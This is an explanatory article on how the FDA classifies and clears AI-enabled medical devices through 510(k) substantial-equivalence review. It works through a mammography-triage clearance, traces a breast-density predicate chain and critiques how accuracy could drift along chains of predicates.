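# Framing novel AI systems as routine software to avoid regulatory review

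## How a product's category decides how much review it gets

Framing a novel AI system as routine software means describing it as a familiar kind of product, one that regulators examine lightly or not at all. The description matters because regulators sort products into categories, and the category largely determines what a company must prove before it can sell a product. Medicine has the longest record of regulating software this way, and most of that record comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts 1,247 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA has allowed onto the market, 1,195 of them because their makers showed that they resembled a device already on sale.

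In premarket review, a regulator checks whether a product is safe and works before anyone may sell it. The FDA has had this power over medical devices since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and the standard is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Review takes time and money on both sides, so the law requires more of it for riskier products than for bandages and hospital gowns.

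### What makes something a device

The legal definition of a device depends on both what a product is and its purpose. As the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) quotes it, a device is an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, laboratory reagent or "other similar or related article". Its purpose must be to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. In 2016 Congress removed certain software functions from the definition.

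The list of objects is so broad that whether a product counts as a device depends mostly on its purpose. The FDA gives the example of a phone app that switches on a small light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it as a general light source, but the same code can be a device, much like an ophthalmoscope, if the maker promotes it to doctors as a lamp for examining patients.

Lawyers call this purpose the intended use. *Meaning of intended uses*, a regulation in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), defines it as "objective intent", which can be shown by a company's statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances of its distribution. Executives' private hopes count only if there is evidence of them. A narrower term, indications for use, covers the particular condition and patients the product is meant for. In the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*,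 a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and "making incisions in the cornea" is an indication for use. Both can affect how the agency classifies a product.

According to *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, an article on wearable monitors, US regulators look at the maker's claims rather than what the product can do, so a product can become a device or stop being one "purely through a change in the manufacturer's description". This slightly overstates the current rule, because the FDA added wording about design and composition in 2021. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), quotes the agency's explanation that product characteristics can count as evidence, and that this had long been its policy. If a company built a heart-rhythm analyzer and labeled it a toy, the FDA could still use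 the design as evidence of its intended use.

### Risk classes and routes to market

Once a product is a device, it falls into one of three classes, into which the FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types. Class I is for the lowest risk, and its makers must meet "general controls": register with the agency, list their products, label them properly and follow good manufacturing practice. Class II, for moderate risk, can add special controls such as a performance standard or a particular test. Class III covers devices that sustain life, go inside the body or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA training talk *How is My Medical Device Classified?* puts about 35% of devices in Class I, 53% in Class II and 9% in Class III, with a few from before 1976 still unclassified.

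The class usually determines the route to market, and there are four that matter here.

An ordinary stethoscope is a Class I device and, like roughly three quarters of Class I device types, is exempt from FDA review before sale. An electronic stethoscope falls under the same regulation but has a different product code (a three-letter label for a group of similar devices). It is in Class II and needs a 510(k).

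A 510(k) is a submission that compares a new device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The maker has to show substantial equivalence, which means that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, is as safe and effective, and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

A device with no predicate goes into Class III by default, however mild its risks. New devices of low or moderate risk can avoid Class III through the De Novo route, which only the first device of a kind has to take. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Natural Cycles, an app for tracking menstrual cycles, which went through De Novo. A competing app, Clue, then went through 510(k) with Natural Cycles as its predicate.

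Mechanical heart valves require premarket approval (PMA), the hardest route. The maker must show directly that the product is safe and effective, without relying on a comparison to an older product.

Companies have an incentive to present a product as a version of something old, because it then faces a comparison with the older product instead of De Novo review or premarket approval. Kim thinks this may help explain why only 16 of the 1,247 AI devices (1.3%) are in Class III, against 22% of all non-exempt devices that the FDA authorized between 2016 and 2024. He suggests that developers may be choosing products that fit Class II to avoid premarket approval.

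Developers may be avoiding Class III, but the low share of AI devices in it is weak evidence of that. Petrick, Chen and colleagues, all FDA staff, point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) that most image-processing devices are in Class II whether they use AI or not, and radiology took up AI early. Software also isn't implanted in patients. The share in Class III would likely be low even if no developer were trying to avoid it.

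Kim's stronger complaint is that the categories depend little on how a product works. He writes that a "medical image analyzer" that outlines organs with a deep-learning model carries the same official risk as one that lets the operator adjust brightness and contrast. Software that analyzes snoring is in Class II, and so is software that assesses a stroke in its first six hours. Petrick and colleagues list technological characteristics among the factors that inform a device's risk level, but Kim argues that in practice these characteristics rarely change the category. He adds that the five largest categories of AI devices, which hold nearly half of all such devices, have no special controls relevant to AI.

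### The maker goes first

The maker of a device proposes its category to the FDA and sends supporting documents. To find the category, the FDA advises makers to search its database for the product code that fits, or to look up how it classified a similar product. If the FDA does not dispute the choice, Kim explains, the device takes on the risk level of that category.

A maker unsure how its product will be classified can ask the agency. For a fee, a "513(g) request" gets the agency's formal view of the classification. Before filing, a maker can also use a "Q-submission" to ask whether reviewers agree with its suggested class or predicate. Petrick and colleagues recommend asking early when the predicate is unclear. Neither a 513(g) response nor Q-submission feedback authorizes the maker to sell the product.

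How much the FDA learns about a product depends on the category its maker proposes. If the maker files a 510(k), reviewers at least read its comparison of the product with a device already on the market. For an exempt device, the FDA gets a registration and a listing. If the maker decides that its software is not a device at all, it doesn't have to submit anything, and its judgment stands until somebody questions it.

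Enforcement discretion works in much the same way. An agency announces that it will not enforce a requirement that legally applies, in this case because the FDA considers the risk low. *Step 7* of the FDA's online guide for software makers gives examples that include body-mass-index calculators and apps that coach people with diabetes or high blood pressure without suggesting specific treatment. The policy does not cover apps that control insulin pumps or software that helps detect disease on a scan. The maker works out whether its product qualifies. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), from the US National Institutes of Health, advises innovators to document thoroughly how they reached that conclusion in case the FDA asks, and for some products this may be the only record that anyone considered whether the policy applied.

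### How software became a device

Some of these products are software as a medical device, which means software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The term covers an app that reads heart tracings to find irregular rhythms, but not the program inside a pacemaker. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, wrote the definition long after regulation of such software began.

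The 1976 amendments came a year before the Apple II computer, and the definition of a device did not mention software. Within a decade, hospitals were using a good deal of it. *Information technologies in the health care system* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1986) records a House subcommittee hearing held on April 21, 1986. Vincent Brannigan, a professor of consumer economics at the University of Maryland, testified about the FDA's attitude to software. In the passage Kim quotes, Brannigan said the agency's staff seemed to think "this is some kind of new bedpan, that it's a thing". He said they were struggling to fit something very strange in with the other things they regulated, so they treated it the same way and did not try to create a separate program.

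Kim concedes that this was perhaps unfair to the people at the FDA. Brannigan's legal argument was also narrower than the joke. He accepted that software inside a device was part of the device, but he objected to regulating as devices programs that evaluate a patient from stored data and never directly examine or treat anyone. He could cite a 1982 federal court opinion that items that only transfer information were not devices. The FDA based its position on software's working connection with hardware and on the word "contrivance" in the statute. When the international forum later wrote its own definition of a device, it added "software" to the list of objects and dropped "contrivance". Kim takes the change as a hint that the US wording never quite fitted software.

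The agency's 1987 draft policy and its 1989 revision brought standalone medical software under device law but left much of it with little oversight. According to Watson and colleagues, the 1987 draft exempted the following from registration, listing and premarket notification: general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and software that left room for "competent human intervention". The last exemption rested on the idea that a clinician who can check an output will catch its errors.

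By 1996 the agency had doubts about that idea. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996) reported that software was becoming so complex that it was hard to decide when practitioners could understand it well enough to notice a significant error. The FDA had approved its first device with neural networks, a reader for cervical smear slides, only a year earlier. The agency withdrew the draft policy in 2005 and did not replace it with another general one. It classified particular types of software instead, and issued guidance on some of the rest.

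Whether Brannigan was right is still in dispute. FDA Law Blog's *When It Comes to Software as a Medical Device (SaMD), FDA Acknowledges* (2017) defends the agency on the grounds that early standalone software fared reasonably well under the 1989 draft, that the FDA coped for years after withdrawing it, and that only the recent wave of digital health products strained the system. Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, agrees that the agency has mostly treated software like tangible devices since the 1980s, but adds that it had long suspected software was different. Kim thinks AI has made the original mistake worse. Engineers write ordinary software function by function, so a reviewer can check what each part is for, but a trained model learns its behavior from data, and the reviewer has to test it to find out what it does.

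That is a good reason to want testing, but a weaker one for saying that AI cannot be a device, since Petrick and colleagues describe tests of the model alone, and of clinicians using it, as critical parts of the review of many AI devices. Calling software a device also gave the FDA authority over it. Brannigan's separate program might have been better, but in 1987 the practical alternative could easily have been no review.

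### Lawful use, a stretched category and a misleading description

A new AI product can end up with a light review for reasons that have little in common.

A maker may take the easier route because its product meets the rules for that category as written. This is lawful even if the maker designed the product to fit the category. A company that drops a treatment-suggestion feature to keep its coaching app under enforcement discretion, for example, has done what the policy encourages. If Kim is right that developers steer toward Class II, most of that steering may be of this kind.

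Alternatively, the regulator may knowingly stretch a category to admit a product it wasn't written for, perhaps because the agency judges the risk to be low or has no better category. Kim's account of the image analyzers seems to fit this case. He observes that the FDA's own definitions separate a machine-learning model from the software around it, yet the agency accepts AI products in older software categories. One can object to that decision without believing that anyone deceived the FDA.

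The third possibility, and the only one that deserves to be called evasion, is that the maker tries to escape review by telling the agency that the product does one thing while building or selling it to do another.

Totals such as "96 percent by 510(k)" are the same in all three cases, but documents can show which one applies. If a submission disclosed the model and explained how it worked, and the FDA cleared it, the agency made the decision and a charge of deception is hard to sustain. A published policy or classification that names the technology is even stronger evidence that the regulator acted knowingly. A maker that asked for the agency's view beforehand and described the product accurately has a good claim to have acted openly. A memo in the maker's own files is weaker evidence, because the maker wrote it about itself.

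A gap between what the company told the regulator and what it said or did elsewhere would be evidence of a misleading description. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021) lists material beyond advertising that can bear on intended use, including internal company documents, directions to the sales force, the well-known uses and abuses of a product, and claims that the company never made to the public.

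Selling a product without a required filing does not prove that a company meant to avoid review. In its 1996 notice, the FDA reported that some manufacturers had marketed software without a premarket submission, although the software was an accessory to a classified device and needed one. The agency thought they had done so "most likely because of confusion" over what its draft policy covered. A confused company and an evasive one look the same from outside, because both have a product on sale and no filing. Internal records could show the difference, but outsiders can seldom read them.

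## The substantial equivalence test, step by step

In September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 products, of which 1,553 (96.2%) had been cleared through 510(k). The other 61 went through De Novo or premarket approval. Kim's earlier count suggests that most of those were De Novo, since it included 52 devices from outside 510(k) and only 16 in Class III.

In 1990, Congress wrote the substantial equivalence test that reviewers already used into section 513(i) of the device law. The statute applies the conditions about safety and "different questions" only if the new device's technological characteristics differ from the predicate's. If the technology and the intended use are both the same, the device meets the definition of substantial equivalence.

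Reviewers apply the statute using a flowchart from the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), guidance for companies and agency staff. The flowchart has five decision points, the last in two parts. Because the FDA relies partly on its earlier judgment of the predicate, the maker mostly has to account for how the new device differs.

### The predicate and the intended use

The reviewer first checks that the predicate is legally valid. It can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976 and does not need premarket approval, a device that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one already cleared through 510(k). A company needs only one predicate but can sometimes cite several, for instance to combine features of two devices with the same intended use. The FDA does not accept a "split predicate", which takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another that has a different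 use. If it did, a company could cite an old X-ray viewer for the intended use and an unrelated neural network for the technology, and claim to resemble both.

The reviewer then compares the device's intended use with the predicate's, relying on the maker's proposed labeling. A difference in the indications for use changes the intended use only if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that a comparison with the predicate cannot settle.

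In one of the FDA's examples, a surgical device had been cleared for destroying heart tissue, and its maker then wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation. The technology was similar, but the treatment requires destroying long lines of tissue in a maze-like pattern, which carries a higher risk of damage. Only a study of patients' outcomes could show that it worked. The agency decided that this was a new intended use and that the device needed premarket approval. It advises reviewers to closely examine certain changes, such as a move from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children or from hospital to home. Even so, new intended uses accounted for only about 10% of refusals when the agency wrote the guidance.

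### The technology

For the third decision, the maker describes the technology of both devices, including their software, and the reviewer looks for significant differences. If there are any, the reviewer must decide whether they raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA defines such a question as one that the new technology raises, that did not apply to the predicate, and that poses a significant concern.

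In one of the FDA's examples, the predicate is a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos and the new device does the same job with a laser. The FDA would refuse the new device because the laser's heat might affect the embryo, a concern that didn't arise with the mechanical tool. But in another example, a knee implant with a new coating passes this step. The FDA asks whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how the implant stays fixed, and both questions apply to any coated knee implant.

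The outcome seems to depend on how broadly the reviewer words the question. If the reviewer of the laser had asked only whether the tool harms the embryo, the question would have been the same for both tools. The guidance has no rule for choosing the level of detail, so the choice is largely a matter of judgment. The FDA reported in 2014 that new devices commonly differ from their predicates in technology, yet it rarely refused one at this step.

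### The data, and what a refusal costs

If a device gets this far, its maker still has to show that it performs as well as the predicate. The reviewer first asks whether the test methods are acceptable, then whether the results demonstrate equivalence. For instance, the maker of a new blood glucose meter can compare the meter's readings with those of an accurate laboratory instrument, as the predicate's maker did, and then compare the two meters' errors.

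By law, the FDA may request only the "minimum required information" to support a decision. Its reviewers therefore start with the written description, move on to laboratory tests, including software validation, and ask for patient data only if those are not enough.

A device fails as a matter of law if it has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. It then falls into Class III automatically, and better test results would not help. The maker can apply for De Novo if the device is eligible, and the FDA typically recommends this in its refusal letter if it thinks the device might qualify. High-risk devices may need premarket approval. A maker that knows its device has no predicate can skip the 510(k) and request De Novo directly.

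Inadequate methods or data have milder consequences than a refusal over technology, which can close the 510(k) route for good. The FDA generally tells the maker what is missing and gives it a chance to respond. If the evidence still falls short, the agency refuses the device, but the maker can file another 510(k) with more data, which takes time and another study.

### When the predicate contains no AI

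In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA (2025) wrote that it can find an AI device substantially equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use. The AI device must not introduce different questions of safety and effectiveness, and it must meet the other requirements of section 513(i).

This restates the statute, without any special exemption for AI. The sentence leaves open when AI does raise a different question. The same draft describes several problems that are unique to trained models, or at least much worse in them. Users may be unable to see how a model reached its output. The model may depend on correlations with no plausible biological explanation, and its accuracy may fall when the incoming data differ from the data its developers used.

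None of these applies to a program that lets a radiologist adjust the brightness of an image. If the reviewer asks how a model performs on scanners missing from its training data, the question is new, and on a strict reading the device should fail. A broader question, such as whether the software measures an organ accurately, also applies to older measuring software, and the maker can answer it with data. The FDA has cleared many AI devices with non-AI predicates, which implies that it usually takes something like the broader view. That reading of "different questions" is debatable, but the FDA has published it as its own.

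The draft also asks makers to state that a device uses AI and to explain how the AI serves the intended use.

In October 2026 the guidance was still a draft. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026, but on October 2 *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that it was now among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. Even the final version would not be binding, since FDA guidance only makes recommendations unless it cites a legal requirement. The rule behind the sentence on equivalence is already law, so it applies whatever the draft's status.

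### A worked example: K252954

MammoSightAI is a program from the Texas company NeuroCareAI that analyzes screening mammograms and tags suspicious ones for radiologists to read first. The FDA cleared it on May 4, 2026, under the number K252954. *MammoSightAI*, a page from the regulatory consulting firm Innolitics, reproduces the clearance letter and the public summary. NeuroCareAI wrote the summary, as the maker does for every 510(k) that includes one.

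The predicate was Saige-Q, another AI program for sorting mammograms, which had been cleared through 510(k). NeuroCareAI described the two products' indications as identical. Both only notify the radiologist, who still reads every exam. Discussing a similar program for strokes, Kim points out that a model able to flag suspicious images must have learned something close to diagnosis. In its summary, NeuroCareAI likewise describes software "designed to detect and classify the presence of malignancy". For the equivalence test, however, the limit in the labeling matters more than what the model could do.

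The company reported "no notable technological differences" between the two programs. Both receive mammograms from the hospital's image archive, filter them, analyze them with an AI algorithm and send back a result. In Innolitics' copy of the summary, the company's only comments on the algorithms themselves are that "there are assumed differences in their implementation", because both are proprietary, and that these differences raise no new questions. NeuroCareAI presumably could not examine a competitor's model, so it could hardly have written more.

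That left the test data, which the company produced by running the program on 1,019 past cases. Of these, 468 were ordinary two-dimensional digital mammograms and 551 were tomosynthesis exams, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the cases without cancer had at least a year of clear follow-up images. The cases came from a different source than the 16,364 images the company had used to develop the model.

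Overall, the program flagged 89.8% of the cancers and correctly left 95.0% of the other cases unflagged. It missed about 33 of the 325 cancers and falsely flagged about 35 of the 694 other cases. Cancer is much rarer in real screening. If 5 women in 1,000 had it, the same rates would produce about 50 false flags and 4 or 5 correct ones.

The summary also compares the program with its predicate. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a program ranks a random cancer case above a random case without cancer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

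| Measure | MammoSightAI | Saige-Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, two-dimensional | 0.975 (0.958–0.993) | 0.966 (0.957–0.975) |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.953 (0.930–0.976) | 0.985 (0.979–0.990) |
| Median processing time, two-dimensional | 25 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| Median processing time, tomosynthesis | 549.5 seconds | 196.8 seconds |

NeuroCareAI called these results comparable, and the FDA accepted the claim of equivalence. That seems fair for two-dimensional mammograms. On tomosynthesis, the new program scored lower, the confidence intervals do not overlap, and it took nearly three times as long. Its AUC beat the company's preset target of 0.95 by only 0.003, and the lower end of the confidence interval is well below the target.

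The gap may not mean MammoSightAI is the worse program, because the two programs' results come from different collections of mammograms, and one collection may have been harder. For the same reason, the similar scores on two-dimensional images are weak evidence that the programs are equally good. The summary has no results from running both programs on the same cases.

Some of the subgroup results also rest on little data. The company reported a perfect AUC of 1.000 for Asian patients, who made up 5.2% of the cases, or about 53. It had no information on race for nearly a third of the cases, and about 84% came from the eastern United States.

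### Kim's case against equivalence

Kim argues that the technology comparison makes no sense for trained models. Two catheters of similar design will probably behave alike, and an engineer can explain why. A model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) reveals little about what it does. Researchers have used convolutional networks, a single family of designs, to recognize speech, read handwritten digits and classify neutrino collisions.

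Models with the same design and task can still differ after training. Kim cites *Convergent Learning* (2016), in which Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points. Some learned features appeared reliably in all four networks, but others had no counterpart in the other networks. He also cites the 2019 BERT paper by Devlin and colleagues. By his account, retraining BERT, an early language model, with a new random final layer each time produced accuracies that varied by tens of percentage points. He concludes that "same technological characteristics" should never be a basis for finding two medical AI systems equivalent.

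He seems to be right about that, and K252954 is a good example. The company's description of how the two programs work would fit almost any program that sorts mammograms, including an inaccurate one. If the FDA had cleared MammoSightAI on the description alone, it would not have known whether the model could find cancer.

But the experiments Kim cites are about what happens during training, and the FDA reviews a model after training. Kim says all current medical models are "locked", meaning they don't keep learning in use. The test on 1,019 cases measured the finished MammoSightAI, however much luck went into producing it. Kim accepts testing as a way to evaluate models, so his argument rules out showing equivalence by describing a model but not by measuring its performance.

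He distrusts that as well, because he finds it unclear what standard the FDA uses to decide that a device with different technology is as safe as its predicate. The tomosynthesis results partly support his view, because the public summary does not give how much worse the new program could have scored and still counted as comparable. A regulator can judge whether two trained models are equivalent, but it would need to test both on the same cases and set the acceptable gap in advance. Chains of predicates make the problem worse, since small losses could add up from one device to the next.

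### Whether 510(k) requires testing

Kim also makes the broader claim that the 510(k) route has "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise". This is close to the wording of section 513(i), which requires the maker of a device with different technology to submit clinical or scientific data only if the FDA deems them necessary. The claim is wrong about how some categories of AI device reach the market and roughly right about others.

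It is wrong for MammoSightAI's category, radiological triage software. A federal regulation sets special controls for that category, which require the maker to test the program by itself and submit the results. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups to calculate a confidence interval for each, and the maker must summarize the results in the labeling. However, the controls require proof of "effective triage" but only suggest faster review of urgent images as a measure. In its summary, NeuroCareAI reported only the program's accuracy and processing time, not whether radiologists got to the cancers sooner.

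For software that marks suspicious spots on an image, such as colon polyps or lung nodules, the FDA has guidance instead. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, issued in 2012 and updated in 2022, has chapters on testing the software alone and on its clinical performance, each with a comparison to the predicate. Its recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignores them needs another way to satisfy the reviewer.

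The guidance does not apply to software that outlines the liver or measures a tumor that someone has already found. Such programs can fall under the same regulation as the detection software, but the special controls in that regulation are voluntary standards for image formats and test patterns, which would apply equally to a deep-learning model and a program without AI. Kim's complaint about missing AI controls holds here, because neither document contains an instruction for the maker of a liver-outlining model to test it on patients' scans.

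Reviewers can still ask for such a test. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA wrote that most 510(k)s need performance data and very few rely on description alone. It also wrote that a change in how software analyzes a patient's anatomy may call for testing on actual patients. The FDA reported in the same document that it requested clinical data for under 10% of 510(k)s. Critics could cite that figure, but it is weak evidence about imaging AI because it is for the Office of Device Evaluation, and a separate office handled radiology at the time.

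Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, has described a stricter rule. According to MedTech Dive, she said developers must train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population. The special controls for triage software nearly make this a written requirement. In categories without such controls, the amount of testing depends on what the reviewer asks for, and outsiders can see only what the maker includes in its summary.

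Kim's main evidence of weak testing is a 2024 survey by Joshi and colleagues, in which only 3% of AI devices came with a disclosed clinical trial. This means that few makers have shown what happens when clinicians use the product. Devices without a trial may still have been tested, since a study on stored images, like NeuroCareAI's, does not usually count as a trial.

The quality of tests on stored images also varies. Kim cites a 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology. Of these, 70 performed worse on data from outside their developers' own collections, about half by 5% or less and a few by more than 20%. A company that tested only on images like those it trained on could therefore report excellent figures for a program that fails at another hospital. NeuroCareAI took its test cases from a separate source, which gives some protection against this.

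The FDA is considering an evaluation for generative AI modeled loosely on how doctors train and qualify. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback to Inform Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) announced a discussion paper on "competency assessment," in which the maker would run benchmark tests on the device and then confirm the results clinically before the device reaches patients. The agency took comments until October 19, 2026. The law firm Katten notes that the paper is for discussion only and does not change what the FDA expects in a submission.

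## What happens when equivalence is claimed repeatedly

Once the FDA clears a device through 510(k), any company can cite it as the predicate for a new device. The company doesn't need the first maker's permission, and it may never have examined the internals of the older product. If the FDA clears the new device, other companies can cite that one too. MammoSightAI, which cited Saige-Q as its predicate, has itself been available as a predicate since May 2026.

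Each time, the reviewer follows the decision steps for one new device and its predicate. The steps don't require a comparison with the first device in the chain, so the latest device can have little in common with the first even when each one is close to its predicate. Critics call this drift "predicate creep". Kim likens the process to a game of telephone and writes that the latest device usually works in a way nobody would recognize from the original.

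One device can also claim equivalence to several predicates. Kim's example is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with six immediate predicates, none of which had its full combination of features. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010. Comparing a device with each predicate separately won't reveal a problem caused by combining features, so the reviewer has to think to ask for tests of the combination.

### From an image viewer to a deep-learning model

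Kim traces the chain of predicates behind WRDensity, a Whiterabbit.ai program that the FDA cleared in October 2020. It sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, from mostly fatty to extremely dense. Radiologists want to know the density because dense tissue can hide a tumor. Makers usually name the predicate in their public 510(k) summaries, so a reader can follow the chain backwards.

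| Cleared | Device | Predicates | What the device did | Accuracy figures in the public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2005 | Sectra IDS5 | An earlier IDS5 | Displayed and manipulated images | None |
| Dec 2007 | WorkstationOne | Three other image workstations | Displayed images and measured regions that the radiologist drew | None |
| Sept 2008 | Quantra | Sectra IDS5 and WorkstationOne | Calculated the volume of dense tissue automatically | None |
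| Dec 2013 | M-Vu Breast Density | Quantra and Volpara | Calculated the area of dense tissue and a density category | None |
| Feb 2018 | DM-Density | M-Vu Breast Density | Did the same from a different image format, with a newer density scale | None |
| Feb 2020 | densityai | DM-Density | Assigned a category from features of the image | Results on 796 cases |
| Oct 2020 | WRDensity | densityai | Assigned a category with deep learning | Results on 871 cases |

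The early products were for viewing images. Sectra, a Swedish company, had used its own older versions as predicates for the IDS5 workstation. Its *510(k) Summary of Safety & Effectiveness* (2003) lists version 7.1 as the predicate for version 10.1. A second *510(k) Summary of Safety & Effectiveness*, from December of that year, cites version 10.1 as the predicate for a model with mammography tools. Kim's chart of the chain stops at 1991, because the FDA did not keep earlier predicate records for this product.

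In its *510(k) Summary of Safety & Effectiveness* (2005), Sectra based its case for safety on trained staff interpreting the images, "providing ample opportunity for competent human intervention". The FDA's 1987 draft policy had relied on the same idea. The argument suits an image viewer, since a radiologist can usually see that a picture is garbled. It is weaker for a program that reports a number, because the radiologist would have to redo the measurement to check it.

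Hologic's Quantra was the first program in this chain to estimate the volume of dense tissue without any drawing by the radiologist. In WorkstationOne, one of its two predicates, the radiologist outlined a region by hand and the software measured it. WorkstationOne's maker, Three Palm Software, wrote in the summary reproduced by Innolitics that the region "is not automatically generated by the computer". Hologic still cited "certain software functions" of WorkstationOne and the Sectra workstation as predicates for Quantra.

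The FDA cleared Quantra 15 days after receiving the submission. FDA records show that a third party had also reviewed it, so the clearance was less hasty than it looks. But Innolitics' copy of the public summary has no accuracy figures. In it, Hologic wrote that it had tested the software under its own procedures and that the submission rated the level of concern for potential hazards as "Minor". The FDA may have seen results that Hologic left out of the summary.

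This step seems the hardest in the table to defend. When the computer decides which tissue is dense, someone has to ask whether it picks the right tissue, a question that doesn't arise when a radiologist draws the outline. Kim objects to the chain because the AI devices' claims of equivalence ultimately depend on non-AI devices. But the largest change in function came in 2008, twelve years before Whiterabbit.ai cited deep learning as a difference.

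The next maker, VuCOMP, measured breast density by area instead of volume. According to Innolitics' *M-VU BREAST DENSITY*, the company submitted no clinical studies but ran several checks on stored images. It compared the program's categories with those of 13 radiologists and confirmed that measured density fell with age, as doctors expect. It also checked that a patient's left and right breasts gave similar results. A program could pass that last check while being consistently wrong, so the comparison with the radiologists matters most, but VuCOMP published no score for it.

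By then the products had begun to cite each other circularly. When Hologic updated Quantra in 2012, it named three predicates, according to Innolitics: the 2008 Quantra, the old Sectra workstation, and Volpara, a rival density program.

Densitas, a Canadian company, then got two programs cleared in a row. Its summary for DM-Density, reproduced by Innolitics, described an area-based method much like VuCOMP's. In October 2019 it submitted densityai as a "Special 510(k)", a shorter form for changes to a maker's own device. Densitas wrote that the focus was compatibility with new mammography machines. Further down, in one row of the comparison table that Innolitics copied, it also disclosed a new method of measurement, which judged features of the image instead of measuring area.

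Whiterabbit.ai cited densityai eight months later. The comparison table reproduced in Innolitics' *WRDensity by Whiterabbit.ai* describes densityai's method as "image feature-based" and WRDensity's as "image feature-based with deep learning". It is unclear which device in the chain first used AI, because Innolitics' database labels the 2018 DM-Density as AI, while Densitas referred only to "proprietary algorithms".

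WRDensity also has better published evidence than most of the products before it. Both WRDensity and densityai have been tested against a panel of radiologists, so it is possible to check whether accuracy fell at this step.

| | densityai | WRDensity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists on the panel | 4 | 5 |
| Dense breasts classed correctly | 393 of 409 (96%) | 414 of 436 (95%) |
| Non-dense breasts classed correctly | 340 of 387 (88%) | 406 of 435 (93%) |

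The two programs are about equally accurate on dense breasts. WRDensity did better on non-dense breasts, by more than chance would usually produce with this many cases. However, Densitas tested its program on images from all the machines it supported, including GE, Siemens and Hologic models, while WRDensity supported only Hologic machines. Whiterabbit.ai may therefore have had the easier test. These figures still don't suggest that accuracy fell with the move to deep learning.

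The FDA cleared every product in the table, from Sectra's viewer to WRDensity, as a "picture archiving and communications system", a name that describes storing and sending images. It has since renamed the category and added "complex quantitative functions" to its definition. Whiterabbit.ai told the FDA about the deep learning, so the agency seems to have stretched the category and later rewritten it to fit. WRDensity's clearance letter includes the FDA's standard sentence finding the device equivalent to products on sale before May 28, 1976, or to reclassified ones that don't need premarket approval.

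### How far accuracy could fall

Small losses could add up along a chain even if every reviewer applied the same rule correctly. Suppose the first device has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of cancers, and the FDA accepts any new device that is no more than 3 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. The lowest sensitivity the rule permits after *n* steps is

90 − 3*n*

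which gives 87, 84, 81, 78 and finally 75% after five steps. Out of 1,000 cancers, the first device would miss 100 and the last would miss 250, though each maker had truthfully reported a small difference.

The 3-point allowance is an illustration, not an FDA rule. The calculation assumes that every maker uses the full allowance, that test results equal true sensitivity, that the patient population stays the same, and that there is no minimum score. If the allowance were 3% of the predicate's sensitivity instead of 3 points, sensitivity after five steps would be about 77%.

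The chance that a series of devices gets steadily worse while each passes as equivalent depends largely on what proof the reviewer accepts. Suppose each new device really is 3 points worse than its predicate. If the maker must show, with a 95% confidence interval, that the loss is smaller than 3 points, each device has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck, and five in a row have about a 1 in 100 million chance. If the reviewer only checks that the measured score is within 3 points of the predicate's, each device has a roughly even chance, and five in a row have about a 1 in 32 chance. Makers can improve those odds by retesting after a failure.

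The size of the test also matters. MammoSightAI's test included 325 cancers, so a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

A fixed minimum, like NeuroCareAI's preset target for MammoSightAI, would stop the decline. With a minimum of 85%, the third device in the example would fail at 84%. Comparing every device with the first one in the chain, on the same cases, would also work, because the total loss could never exceed 3 points.

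Devices in real chains may well improve instead. Later makers have more data and better methods, and a hospital choosing between two density programs has little reason to buy the less accurate one unless it is cheaper. Makers also tend to test against biopsies or panels of radiologists, so each device has to agree with something outside the chain. The few published comparisons are mixed: WRDensity scored higher than densityai on non-dense breasts, and MammoSightAI scored lower than Saige-Q on tomosynthesis. But the makers used different test cases, so neither difference is a reliable measure of drift.

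The arithmetic also works only if both devices do the same job. If the predicate detects broken bones and the new device detects tumors, there is no common sensitivity to subtract from, and the evidence for the new device must come entirely from its own test results.

### What larger studies have found

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2023) traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices had a non-AI device as their immediate predicate. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology.

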